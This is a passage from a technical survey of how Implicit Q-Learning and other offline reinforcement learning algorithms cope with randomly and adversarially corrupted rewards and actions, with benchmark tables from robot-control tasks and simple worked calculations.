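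They also prove that, without full coverage, an algorithm that doesn't know whether its data is corrupted must sometimes fail badly on corrupted data if it finds the best policy on clean data. Their example has two options, which could be two doses. Dose A appears in 10% of the records with an average reward of 1, and dose B in the other 90% with an average reward of 0.5. The records would be the same whether A really is better or A is worth 0 and an attacker has altered every record of it.

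Applying the template formula to this example shows what weighted imitation does with the ambiguity:

| Method | Chance of choosing A | Loss if the records are true | Loss if the records of A are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (β = 0) | 10% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Weighted imitation, β = 1 | 15% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Weighted imitation, β = 3 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Always choose the higher value | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

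For β = 3, the weight of A relative to B is exp(3 × 0.5), or about 4.5, so the chance of choosing A is 0.1 × 4.5 / (0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9), or 33%. The impossibility result does not apply to weighted imitation, but only because weighted imitation does not find the best policy on clean data, however much data it has. The values only partly determine which action it chooses, so it loses less than a greedy policy when the records are false and more when they are true.

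A better theoretical rate has not produced higher scores than IQL's. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that gives less weight to records that are unusual compared with the rest of the dataset. Its corruption error grows in proportion to ζ/N rather than √(ζ/N), so the error is much smaller when corruption is rare, but the algorithm must be given ζ. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a practical version built on MSG averaged 34.0 under random corruption, double MSG's 17.0 but below IQL's 43.6.

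Recent theory has not closed the gap for IQL. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to problems with more features than records. However, the loss still grows with √ε when the data covers only one good policy, and the paper analyzes value iteration and actor-critic methods, not weighted imitation.

Work on expectiles has addressed a different question. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) proves again that a high expectile approaches the maximum. *QHyer* (2026) separates the error caused by the expectile's shortfall from the maximum and the error in the value estimates. Its proof uses the expectile's property of changing at most in proportion to changes in its inputs. This property rules out sudden jumps, but not the unlimited rise in the three-dose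 example.

### The cost of imitation on clean data

Experiments also show that weighted imitation loses performance on clean data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trained value functions and then extracted policies from them in different ways. They varied the amount of data for each stage and tuned each extraction method's settings separately, across 15,488 runs.

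The main rival to weighted imitation was DDPG+BC, which combines deep deterministic policy gradient with behavior cloning. It climbs the critic's gradient, as in the version of IQL that collapsed, but a second term rewards the policy for staying close to recorded actions. DDPG+BC matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. With IQL's value functions, the average scores were:

| Task | Weighted imitation | DDPG+BC |
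|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 53 | 52 |
| Walker2d | 73 | 81 |
| Kitchen (robot arm) | 80 | 86 |
| Ant Maze, large | 12 | 17 |
| Ant Maze, large, varying goals | 51 | 58 |
| Robot manipulation from images | 23 | 20 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 |
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 |

The drop in performance is small on Hopper and Walker2d, the tasks in the component-removal experiment. It is largest where the data comes from programs that explored widely and contains few good actions to copy.

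Park and colleagues offer three explanations, which have different implications for corrupted data. One is that weighted imitation can only blend recorded actions, so it cannot reach a better action outside their range. This limit helps on corrupted data because it also keeps the policy away from actions outside that range that the critic overrates. Another is that weighted imitation can drift back toward behavior cloning. All its weights are positive, so a flexible network with little data can memorize every recorded action, good or bad. The policy then loses the information in the value function, but this does less harm when the value function is wrong.

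Park and colleagues' remaining explanation, that a few records with high advantages can dominate training, counts against imitation in both settings. The single false record did this in the uncapped batch described earlier. On the smallest Ant Maze dataset, they found severe overfitting at a setting equivalent to β = 3, the value used in the corruption tests.

Park and colleagues advise against weighted imitation regardless of how the value function is learned. Their evidence comes from clean data, so DDPG+BC may not keep its lead on corrupted data. Still, their results show that IQL's critic can usefully guide the policy near the recorded actions. In another experiment, they kept a trained IQL policy fixed and, when running it, moved each action a small step up the critic's gradient. This improved performance on many tasks. Yang and colleagues' version collapsed, but it had nothing to keep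 the policy near the data, so the collapse does not prove that every use of the gradient is harmful.

Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues (2026) also find that IQL's policies fall short of what the data allows. In *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, they briefly retrain a policy while it carries out a task. Every few steps, they train it on recorded sequences that start near the current state and have high estimated returns for the current goal. This substantially improved a version of IQL for tasks with varying goals, without new data. However, the selection relies on the critic, so falsely high value estimates could lead to retraining on the wrong sequences.

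## Corrupted rewards

Corrupted rewards lower IQL's scores less than most other errors in the data do. In the main tests by Yang and colleagues, IQL averages 59.1 across the three robots when random numbers replace 30% of the rewards, and 57.8 when the same share of rewards change sign. Its estimated average on clean data is about 63.

| Method | Random: HalfCheetah | Random: Walker2d | Random: Hopper | Flipped: HalfCheetah | Flipped: Walker2d | Flipped: Hopper |
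|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 42.3 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 42.6 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| Decision Transformer | 39.2 | 65.5 | 78.0 | 37.0 | 64.9 | 68.6 |
| CQL | 32.6 | 69.4 | 70.8 | −1.7 | 67.0 | 49.6 |
| SQL | 41.7 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 42.9 | 78.1 | 57.9 |
| EDAC | 38.6 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 40.3 | 57.3 | 21.2 |
| MSG | 17.5 | 18.4 | 24.9 | 47.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| BC | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 35.8 | 16.0 | 19.5 |

IQL has the highest score in only one column, HalfCheetah under random replacement, but its score never collapses. CQL matches IQL on two robots under random replacement but fails completely on HalfCheetah under sign flips. SQL scores slightly higher than IQL under sign flips but only half as high on Walker2d under random replacement. Decision Transformer is the only other method that uses rewards and holds up in all six columns, and like IQL, it learns its policy by supervised learning.

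HalfCheetah is a weak test of robustness to false rewards, because rewards matter little there. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) reports a score of 44.3 for IQL with clean rewards. BC, which ignores rewards, scores only 8.5 points lower, at 35.8. On Walker2d and Hopper, IQL trained on corrupted rewards scores three to five times as high as BC, so it must still be learning something from those rewards.

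Results on the medium-expert datasets are similar. Under random replacement, IQL scores 93.4 on HalfCheetah, 110.7 on Walker2d and 78.6 on Hopper, compared with 59.9, 97.9 and 52.4 for BC. IQL's Hopper score varies widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 31.0, and is below CQL's 90.8.

### What a false reward cannot change

Suppose the outcome scores in the hospital archive are wrong, but the readings, the doses and the readings at the following visit are correct. IQL's value estimates will be wrong, but weighted imitation uses them only to weight the recorded doses. At worst, it will favor the worst doses that doctors gave. EDAC has no such limit, because false rewards can also raise its estimates for doses nobody gave, and its policy can move toward them.

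Xu and colleagues describe this as a basic difficulty for an attacker. In online learning, false rewards can steer a program away from good behavior so that it never collects examples of it, whereas the good behavior in a fixed dataset remains there whatever the rewards are.

This protection depends on the worst behavior in the data. When Xu and colleagues inverted every reward in the medium-replay datasets, IQL scored 1.1 on HalfCheetah and −0.2 on Walker2d, about the same as a random policy. Those datasets include poor behavior from early in training, and IQL evidently learned to copy it. Intact actions alone therefore can't explain a score of 65.3 on Walker2d, so the corrupted rewards that produced that score must still rank good behavior above bad.

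### How false rewards average out

A short calculation shows why the ranking can survive. The critic minimizes squared error, so it learns the average of the rewards it sees for similar transitions. Take a group of such transitions whose true reward is r, and corrupt 30% of them:

- Random replacement draws from a range centered on zero, so the average becomes 0.7r + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7r.
- A sign flip turns r into −r, so the average becomes 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r.

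Both results are positive multiples of the true reward. If every reward shrinks to 40% of its size, every policy's return does too, so the best policy doesn't change.

Corrupted rewards make IQL favor good actions less strongly. Q, V and the advantage all shrink in the same proportion as the rewards, because scaling a set of values scales its expectile by the same factor. Flipping 30% of the rewards scales them by 0.4 on average, so with β = 3 the imitation weight becomes exp(3 × 0.4 × advantage), or exp(1.2 × advantage). The average effect is the same as keeping the true rewards and lowering β from 3 to 1.2, or to 2.1 for random replacement.

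Yang and colleagues also doubled the corruption scale on Walker2d and Hopper. Random replacements then range from −60 to 60, which leaves the average reward at 0.7r. A flipped reward becomes −2r, so the average falls to 0.7r − 0.6r = 0.1r and the effective β falls to 0.3. IQL is behavior cloning at β = 0, so flipping rewards at the doubled scale should bring its scores close to those of behavior cloning.

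The table lists these predictions next to the measured scores. The fourth column applies each effective β to the earlier example of three equally common doses worth 0, 1 and 2. With true rewards, the best dose gets 95% of the imitation weight.

| Change to 30% of rewards | Average reward | Effective β | Weight on best dose | IQL, Walker2d | IQL, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, −30 to 30 | 0.7r | 2.1 | 88% | 65.3 | 69.7 |
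| Random, −60 to 60 | 0.7r | 2.1 | 88% | 56.0 | 62.1 |
| r becomes −r | 0.4r | 1.2 | 72% | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| r becomes −2r | 0.1r | 0.3 | 44% | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| Behavior cloning | not used | 0 | 33% | 16.0 | 19.5 |

Doubling the random range lowers IQL's score by 8 or 9 points, while doubling the flips lowers it by 51 points on Walker2d and 33 on Hopper. With doubled flips, IQL scores only slightly above BC, as the calculation predicts.

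By the same arithmetic, if a share c of the rewards change sign, the average is (1 − 2c)r, which stays positive until c reaches the breaking point of 50%. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues report that the learner usually does almost as well as on clean data when fewer than half of the rewards are inverted at random. For IQL, flipping 30% lowered the score from 44.3 to 43.5 on HalfCheetah and from 80.2 to 78.7 on Walker2d, an even smaller loss than in Yang and colleagues' separate runs.

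### Where the averaging argument is weak

The argument assumes that the critic pools similar transitions, since almost no state occurs twice. But the critic also has many chances to memorize transitions individually. Yang and colleagues train for three million steps on batches of 256, so even a dataset of a million transitions would pass through the critic 768 times.

If the network did memorize individual rewards, a record with a falsely high reward would get a high advantage, and the policy would copy its action. When the errors are random, those records are a random sample of real behavior, so the policy would drift toward BC. But IQL scores far above BC in every row of the table except the doubled flips.

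The corruptions also differ in how much noise they add. For a true reward of 3, the standard deviation of the corrupted rewards is 2.3 times their average under ordinary flips, 4.6 times under random replacement, 9.1 times under the doubled random range and 13.7 times under doubled flips. IQL's Walker2d scores fall as this ratio rises. Its Hopper scores don't, since ordinary flips do more harm there than either kind of random replacement. Doubled flips combine the smallest effective β with the most noise, so the near-BC scores can't show which is responsible. Yang and colleagues did not try raising β to 30 for that test, which would help to separate the two because it would restore the original weights if shrinkage were the only problem.

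Much of this noise cancels out because a value estimate adds up many rewards. At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum over a long run is 100 times the average reward, but if the errors at different steps are independent, the standard deviation of their sum is only about 7 times that of a single error. Noise that is 4.6 times the average reward at a single step is therefore about a third of the average return. This helps IQL less than it may seem to, because the imitation weights depend on the advantage, which is a small difference between two large values.

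The predicted fall in β also assumes that nobody rescales the rewards after corrupting them. Sign flips shrink the gap in return between the best and worst runs, so dividing the rewards by that gap, as Kostrikov and colleagues do, would undo part of the effect. Yang and colleagues do not list this rescaling among their settings.

A critic that learned the median instead of the mean would avoid the shrinkage. If 70% of the rewards in a group equal r, their median is r, however false the others are. Robust IQL (RIQL) trains its critics with the Huber loss, which treats large errors more like a median does. Under random replacement, it scores 83.2 on Walker2d and 84.8 on Hopper, and these scores barely change when the range doubles (81.5 and 85.0). Under doubled flips, it scores 81.1 on Walker2d, where IQL scores 22.9. On Hopper, though, its score falls from 65.8 with ordinary flips to 35.5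 with doubled flips. Doubling the flips would not change the median, so this drop has another cause.

### The survival instinct

A rival explanation is that the rewards may not need to be correct. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, including IQL, on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks such as opening drawers and inserting pegs.

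On Hopper's "medium" dataset, recorded from one moderately competent policy, a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC scored higher with wrong rewards than with the true ones. It scored 84.8 with the true rewards, 94.0 with zeros, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with reversed ones.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the combined effect of pessimistic algorithms and the way people collect data. Pessimistic algorithms avoid actions that lead outside the recorded data, a tendency they call the survival instinct, and staying inside the data often requires good behavior. For example, a Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings mostly show good behavior. A policy that tries to stay in familiar states for as long as possible will learn not to fall, whatever the reward labels are.

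Their theorem states when this works. It has three main conditions:

1. The dataset covers every state and action that the best policy would visit.
2. The algorithm is pessimistic enough. It must do well under every reward function that agrees with the recorded labels, including functions that assign very low rewards to anything outside the data.
3. The data has a positive bias. Any policy that stays within the data and nearly maximizes the false reward must also be nearly the best by the true reward.

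The learned policy then comes close to the best possible true return and seldom leaves the recorded states. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and several other algorithms meet the pessimism condition. Their proofs do not cover IQL, which they say has no explicit pessimism but can sometimes be pessimistic enough.

The table shows a selection of IQL's scores.

| Dataset | BC | IQL, true rewards | IQL, zeros | IQL, random | IQL, reversed |
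|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 35.9 | 43.7 | 36.1 | 35.3 | 18.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 92.9 | 96.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 |
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 53.6 | 109.2 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 94.5 |

The HalfCheetah results mostly follow from IQL's equations. If every reward is zero, every value is zero, so all advantages are zero and all imitation weights are 1. IQL then reduces to behavior cloning (BC). Random rewards between 0 and 1 average to 0.5 for every action, so again no action has an advantage over another. Reversed rewards favor the worst recorded actions, and the scores fall well below BC's except on the expert dataset, which has few bad actions to copy. HalfCheetah recordings all have the same length, so they lack the bias that makes staying within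 the data a guide to good behavior.

A constant reward can change what IQL learns when recordings differ in length, as they do in Meta-World's peg insertion task. IQL succeeded 60% of the time with true rewards, 61% with zero rewards and 34% with random rewards, while BC succeeded 58% of the time. A successful run ends early and a failed one lasts 500 steps, so random rewards, which average 0.5 per step, make failure look more rewarding than success. With reversed rewards, which are never negative in this task, IQL succeeded 11% of the time.

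The Hopper results are harder to explain by averaging. With reversed rewards on the medium-expert dataset, IQL scored 94.5, far above BC's 53.6, even though those rewards should have made it prefer the worst actions. Something like the survival instinct may well explain this. The scores call for some caution, because Li and colleagues chose IQL's settings separately for each type of false reward using the true scores of trial runs, which someone with only false rewards could not do.

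The survival instinct is still an unlikely explanation for IQL's results in the corruption tests. Those tests used medium-replay datasets, which Li and colleagues found to have little positive bias on Hopper and Walker2d because many different policies contributed to them. Algorithms trained on these datasets generally did worse with false rewards than with true ones. IQL's own scores were very low, between 0.2 and 16.5, but they are not a fair test because Li and colleagues had removed the transitions in which the robot falls. Even with true rewards, that step alone cut IQL's score from 61.0 to 6.1 on Hopper and from 57.7 to 0.7 on Walker2d.

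HalfCheetah needed no such removal, so it offers a cleaner comparison. On its medium-replay dataset, IQL scores about 36 with uninformative rewards and about 44 with true ones. With 30% of the rewards corrupted, it scores 42.3 or 42.6, much closer to the result for true rewards. One would expect this if the critic averages out most of the errors. If the rewards hardly mattered, these scores would all be similar.

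### Sparse rewards

IQL's tolerance largely disappears in Ant Maze, where the program earns a reward only for reaching the goal. Yang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the rewards at a scale they list as 30, which presumably means random values between −30 and 30.

| Ant Maze task | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 12.4 | 61.0 |
| Medium, diverse | 8.3 | 22.9 |
| Large, play | 0.6 | 27.7 |
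| Large, diverse | 1.1 | 20.2 |

BC, Decision Transformer, EDAC and CQL scored zero on all four tasks, so IQL still did best among the unmodified methods. But on clean data, IQL averaged 63 over six Ant Maze datasets, including some easier ones.

Replacing 20% of the rewards leaves an average of 0.8r, so better outcomes still have higher average rewards. But the true rewards are tiny compared with the noise. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point and every other step earns nothing. A run's true contribution to the average return is then at most 0.8. The false rewards have a standard deviation of about 7.7 per step, which adds up to about 55 over a long run. To reduce this noise to 0.1, the critic would have to average some 300,000 independent runs. In the running and hopping tasks, every step brings a reward, so the true signal accumulates along with the noise.

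A median would ignore the false rewards here too, because 80% of the rewards at any point in the maze are correct. RIQL's higher scores fit this explanation, although its results on the two "diverse" tasks vary widely, with standard deviations of 17.9 and 17.0.

### Targeted changes

Averaging also fails when the errors are not spread evenly. In the calculation above, good and bad actions have the same share of false rewards. If false rewards are concentrated on particular actions, they can reverse the ranking even when most of the dataset is correct.

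Xu and colleagues designed reward changes for this purpose. They limited the largest single change and the total amount of change to what randomly flipping 30% of the rewards would require, and they assumed that the attacker does not know which algorithm the victim will use. IQL's scores on the medium-replay datasets were:

| Rewards | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44.3 | 80.2 |
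| 30% flipped at random | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Targeted changes | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| All inverted | 1.1 | −0.2 |

On Walker2d, random flips lowered IQL's score by 1.5 points, while targeted changes lowered it by 48.3. On HalfCheetah, which looks safer, an older attack that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning brought IQL's score down to 1.7, almost as low as inverting every reward did. Yang and colleagues' "adversarial" reward test flips signs in a random 30% of records, so it does not measure the effect of targeted attacks. IQL's good scores in that test show that it tolerates large errors in randomly chosen records, but they are not evidence that it tolerates deliberate tampering.

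Researchers have continued to develop such attacks. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that earlier ones were inefficient because they applied the same limit to the changes in every record. It concludes from its own, more selective attack that current offline algorithms are fragile. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) examines when reward poisoning is possible in problems where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features.

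## Corrupted actions

Random errors in the recorded actions do IQL little harm, although they might be expected to be worse than false rewards, which still leave it real behavior to copy. After Yang and colleagues added noise to 30% of the actions, IQL averaged 63.3 across the three robots, compared with 59.1 when they replaced the same share of rewards with random numbers. When they instead altered actions in ways chosen to do harm, the average fell to 31.0.

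| Method | Random: HalfCheetah | Random: Walker2d | Random: Hopper | Adversarial: HalfCheetah | Adversarial: Walker2d | Adversarial: Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 42.2 | 71.3 | 76.3 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 37.9 |
| RIQL | 42.9 | 84.6 | 90.6 | 31.7 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| EDAC | 47.4 | 83.2 | 100.8 | 32.7 | 41.9 | 25.7 |
| SQL | 42.9 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 30.0 |
| CQL | 19.9 | 62.7 | 69.8 | −2.3 | 27.0 | 32.2 |
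| MSG | 52.0 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 5.4 | 23.0 |
| BC | 36.2 | 18.1 | 22.8 | 14.0 | 5.4 | 15.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 36.3 | 10.3 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 9.5 | 14.0 |

IQL is not unusually tolerant of corrupted actions. EDAC has a higher average than IQL under both kinds of change, and SQL's average is level with IQL's. Among the unmodified methods, IQL leads only on Hopper under adversarial changes.

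### Why random noise largely cancels

IQL uses a recorded action in the imitation loss as the target that the policy copies, and in the value losses as an input to the critic. The critic learns what return to expect after that action.

With the deterministic policy in these tests, the imitation loss is a weighted squared distance, so for a group of similar states the best output is a weighted average of the recorded actions:

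π(s) = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(β × advantageᵢ).

Errors in the actions therefore average out, much as random errors in rewards do. The test adds noise to 30% of the records, drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 standard deviations, so the noise has mean 0 and variance 1/3. This adds 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 squared standard deviations to the variance of the recorded actions and does not shift their average. The error in an average of n similar records is typically √(0.1/n) standard deviations, or 0.1 for ten records and 0.03 for a hundred.

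BC copies actions and uses no values, so it directly tests whether the noise harms imitation. It scores 35.8, 16.0 and 19.5 on the three robots with clean actions and 36.2, 18.1 and 22.8 with noisy actions, so the noise did no measurable harm.

The noise cancels more slowly in IQL than in BC because IQL's average gives most of the weight to a few records. In the earlier example of three equally common doses, the best dose received 95% of the weight. With those weights, thirty records reduce noise only about as well as eleven equally weighted ones. The noise also cancels only if the weights don't depend on it. If the critic overrates actions in one direction, records whose actions the noise moved in that direction will get more weight, and the average will shift the same way.

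*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* gives a similar explanation for a result from online fine-tuning, in which the program keeps collecting data after offline training and the stored records are again corrupted. Making more updates for each new trajectory helped when actions were corrupted but slightly lowered performance overall. The paper attributes the benefit to the policy update, which resembles supervised learning and so shares its tolerance of noise.

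Supervised learning can't be the whole explanation, though. Decision Transformer also learns its policy that way and performs well with false rewards, but it scores below BC on Walker2d and Hopper when actions are noisy. Yang and colleagues do not explain this drop.

### What the noise does to the critic

Corrupted actions are less of a problem for the critic than they might seem, because the reward and next state are unchanged. The Q-target for each altered record is therefore still correct, but it is assigned to the wrong action.

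Suppose doctors gave doses of 3, 4 and 5, and a clerk randomly mislabeled some of them. The critic's value for "4" becomes an average over all the doses recorded as 4, so good and bad doses look more alike than they are. If value rises linearly with dose and, in standardized units, the true doses in similar states have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.1, the critic's learned slope shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91% of its true size. For IQL, this is like lowering β from 3 to 2.7. Doubling the scale of the noise raises its variance to 0.4, and the slope falls to 71%. The shrinkage is worse if doctors treat similar patients almost identically, because the noise is then larger relative to the real differences in dose.

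### Why an ensemble method copes with this noise

The same reasoning suggests why EDAC does so well. Its policy is trained to choose actions with high Q-values rather than to imitate recorded actions, so a corrupted action never becomes a target for the policy. Corrupted actions enter EDAC only as inputs to the critics, and the rewards and next states in its Q-targets remain correct. Corrupted rewards and next states put errors directly into the Q-targets, and those errors spread from state to state.

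True rewards and next states are not enough to protect EDAC, however. Observation corruption also leaves them intact, yet it reduces EDAC to about the level of a random policy. This may be because a single action usually affects the return much less than the state does. A robot that pushes slightly too hard at one step can correct itself at the next, so the return recorded for the true action is nearly right for the false one. But an upright robot and a falling one have very different expected returns, so assigning one's return to the other makes the critics' estimates badly wrong. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

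EDAC's advantage is also fragile. When Yang and colleagues doubled the scale of the random noise, its Hopper score fell from 100.8 to 31.9, while IQL's barely moved, from 76.3 to 75.1. On the medium-expert datasets, at the ordinary scale, IQL is far ahead:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 88.6 | 112.7 | 77.8 |
| RIQL | 92.9 | 113.5 | 92.6 |
| SQL | 89.8 | 109.7 | 59.1 |
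| CQL | 67.5 | 109.2 | 83.5 |
| BC | 61.2 | 89.5 | 50.4 |
| EDAC | 45.4 | 48.4 | 23.5 |

Differences in the variety of the data may explain this reversal. The medium-replay datasets contain many real attempts at unusual actions, and the critics learn from the outcomes which actions fail. The medium-expert datasets come from competent policies and contain fewer such attempts, so many of their unusual actions are corrupted copies of good ones, still paired with the good outcomes. EDAC can drift toward these actions, while IQL's weighted average stays near the middle of the recorded actions.

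### Adversarial changes and false credit

The adversarial search moves each selected action in 100 small steps toward lower estimated value, up to one standard deviation in every dimension. The same direction tends to be harmful in similar states, so the altered actions tend to shift in the same direction, and averaging doesn't cancel the error. If 30% of the actions move by one standard deviation in the same direction, the average moves by 0.3 standard deviations, no matter how many records there are.

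The next table compares these shifts with the scores on the two robots that Yang and colleagues tested at both scales. Shifts are in standard deviations, and added variance is in squared standard deviations.

| Change to 30% of actions | Shift in average action | Added variance | Walker2d: BC | Walker2d: IQL | Walker2d: RIQL | Hopper: BC | Hopper: IQL | Hopper: RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
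| Random, scale 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 18.1 | 71.3 | 84.6 | 22.8 | 76.3 | 90.6 |
| Random, scale 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 13.3 | 69.9 | 82.9 | 16.0 | 75.1 | 92.7 |
| Adversarial, scale 1 | up to 0.3 | up to 0.21 | 5.4 | 27.5 | 66.1 | 15.5 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Adversarial, scale 2 | up to 0.6 | up to 0.84 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 21.8 | 23.8 |

The direction of the errors matters more than their size. Random noise at scale 2 typically moves an altered action by 1.15 standard deviations, more than the adversarial search is allowed to move it at scale 1. Yet the random noise barely lowers IQL's score, while the smaller adversarial changes cut it by half or more.

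The imitation weights are meant to favor good actions, but they don't screen out harmful corrupted ones, because each corrupted action is recorded with the outcome of the original action. Suppose the right dose for a group of patients is 4, and a dose of 7 would lower the return by 2 points. Someone changes 30% of the recorded doses from 4 to 7. Those patients actually received 4 and did well, so the critic learns that 7 works just as well. Every record therefore gets the same weight, and the policy prescribes the average dose, 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.9.

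If doctors had really given 30% of the patients a dose of 7, those patients would have had worse outcomes, and the critic could have learned this. With β = 3, a record of the good dose would count exp(3 × 2), about 403, times as much as a record of the bad one, and the policy would prescribe 4.003. Weighted imitation can therefore reject bad actions when the data include their bad outcomes, but not when a false entry pairs them with the good outcome of a different action.

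If the archive also contains patients who truly received 7, the critic averages their poor outcomes with the falsely good ones, which weakens the false credit. Using two critics also helps. Yang and colleagues found that IQL with a single critic did notably worse than the usual version, which takes the smaller of two estimates, under most types of corruption other than next-state corruption. They argue that estimates for corrupted records are less certain, so taking the minimum lowers those records' values and therefore their weights. RIQL extends this protection by using a low quantile of several critics' estimates. At scale 1, it scores far higher than IQL on Walker2d and Hopper.

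At scale 2 the protection fails, and RIQL scores only a few points more than IQL. No method that Yang and colleagues tested at this scale scored above 10 on Walker2d or 24 on Hopper. RIQL's failure is surprising because a larger alteration ought to be more unusual and cause more disagreement. Perhaps the remaining weight on the false actions is enough to spoil the policy when each action is twice as far off, but the published results don't settle this.

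Harmful errors can share a direction even without an attacker. A clerk who sometimes misses the decimal point in 4.0 records 40, never 0.4. If this happens in 1% of the records, the average rises from 4 to 4.36. Squared error gives such outliers their full influence on imitation, and RIQL doesn't change this because it applies its Huber loss to the critics instead. The random test provides little evidence about such errors, since its noise is symmetric and bounded.

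### Corrupted actions in Ant Maze

Yang and colleagues also added random noise at scale 1 to 20% of the actions in Ant Maze. IQL's scores on this data are close to the clean-data scores that *Drift Q-Learning* lists from earlier work, although the two sets of scores come from separate runs.

| Ant Maze task | IQL, clean data | IQL, noisy actions | RIQL, noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 66 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
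| Medium, diverse | 74 | 65.6 | 62.3 |
| Large, play | 42 | 33.1 | 33.2 |
| Large, diverse | 30 | 33.7 | 30.9 |

IQL loses about 4 points on average when actions are corrupted. With 20% of the rewards corrupted instead, it scored between 0.6 and 12.4 on these tasks. Corrupted rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal, which corrupted actions leave unchanged. RIQL's changes to IQL don't improve scores under mild, random action noise on these tasks.

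BC, Decision Transformer and EDAC all scored zero. For BC, at least, this is weak evidence about tolerance of corruption, because it scores only 0 or 1 on the same tasks with clean data.

### Deterministic and Gaussian policies

In the original, Gaussian version of IQL, the mean μ of the policy's normal distribution depends on the state, while its standard deviation σ is the same in every state. For each dimension of the action, the imitation loss is then, apart from a constant,

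weight × [(a − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ].

For any fixed σ, the best μ is the same weighted average as before, so zero-mean noise should widen the distribution without moving its center. Yet the Gaussian version generally did worse than the deterministic one on corrupted data. Since the ideal averages are identical, the explanation must involve how training proceeds or how the policy chooses actions. Yang and colleagues ran the comparison with 10% of each of the four elements corrupted, so it does not show that false actions caused the difference.

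RIQL is less sensitive to the choice between a Gaussian and a deterministic version. The Gaussian version sometimes beat the deterministic one, varied less between runs and needed less tuning, but the deterministic version could do better on average at higher corruption rates.

The spread of the policy matters more once a program starts exploring. *Robust Policy Expansion* measured the kurtosis of policies trained on Hopper data, a statistic that rises when extreme values are common. Kurtosis was about 0.3 for IQL with clean data and much higher after random corruption, and RIQL's policies had even heavier tails than IQL's. Heavy tails do limited harm in offline tests, which use only the most probable action, but during online fine-tuning the program also tries the extreme actions. A deterministic policy avoids those tails but explores poorly, and in the paper's Hopper tests it could lower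 performance during fine-tuning.

That paper also re-ran the offline test with random action noise, using five seeds instead of four and two million training steps instead of three:

| Run | Method | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | IQL | 42.2 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | RIQL | 42.9 | 84.6 | 90.6 |
| *Robust Policy Expansion*, 2025 | IQL | 42.9 | 64.7 | 93.4 |
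| *Robust Policy Expansion*, 2025 | RIQL | 43.5 | 85.9 | 75.9 |

RIQL keeps its lead on Walker2d but loses it on Hopper, and its average lead shrinks from 9.4 points to 1.4. Hopper scores vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.4 for IQL in the original test, so neither Hopper ranking is reliable. The 2025 method needs exact action probabilities, so its policies were presumably not deterministic. If so, IQL's score of 93.4 shows that it can tolerate noisy actions without a deterministic policy.

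### Bad actions that were really carried out

A dataset can also contain bad actions that someone really took. The recorded reward and next state are then the real consequences of those actions, as with the doctors who truly prescribed 7. IQL's weights are designed for such data. The medium-replay datasets, for example, include clumsy early attempts. With clean data, *Drift Q-Learning* lists scores of 45, 73 and 95 for IQL on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. It lists 36, 22 and 30 for BC, which copies the clumsy attempts along with the rest.

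Random actions during collection still do harm, because they change the rest of the run. A robot that stumbles may never reach the goal, so the dataset contains fewer successful runs to copy. Altering the recorded actions afterward keeps the successful runs in the dataset but gives some of their steps the wrong action.

The random-action test in *Drift Q-Learning*, from June 2026, appears to be of this kind, because it changes how the data is collected. It covers two tasks, moving a cube with a robot arm and steering a four-legged robot through a large maze, at three levels of randomness up to 40%. The project page, however, describes the test as replacing actions in the datasets, which would mean the records were altered. The difference matters because IQL's weights can filter out bad actions only if the recorded outcomes match those actions.

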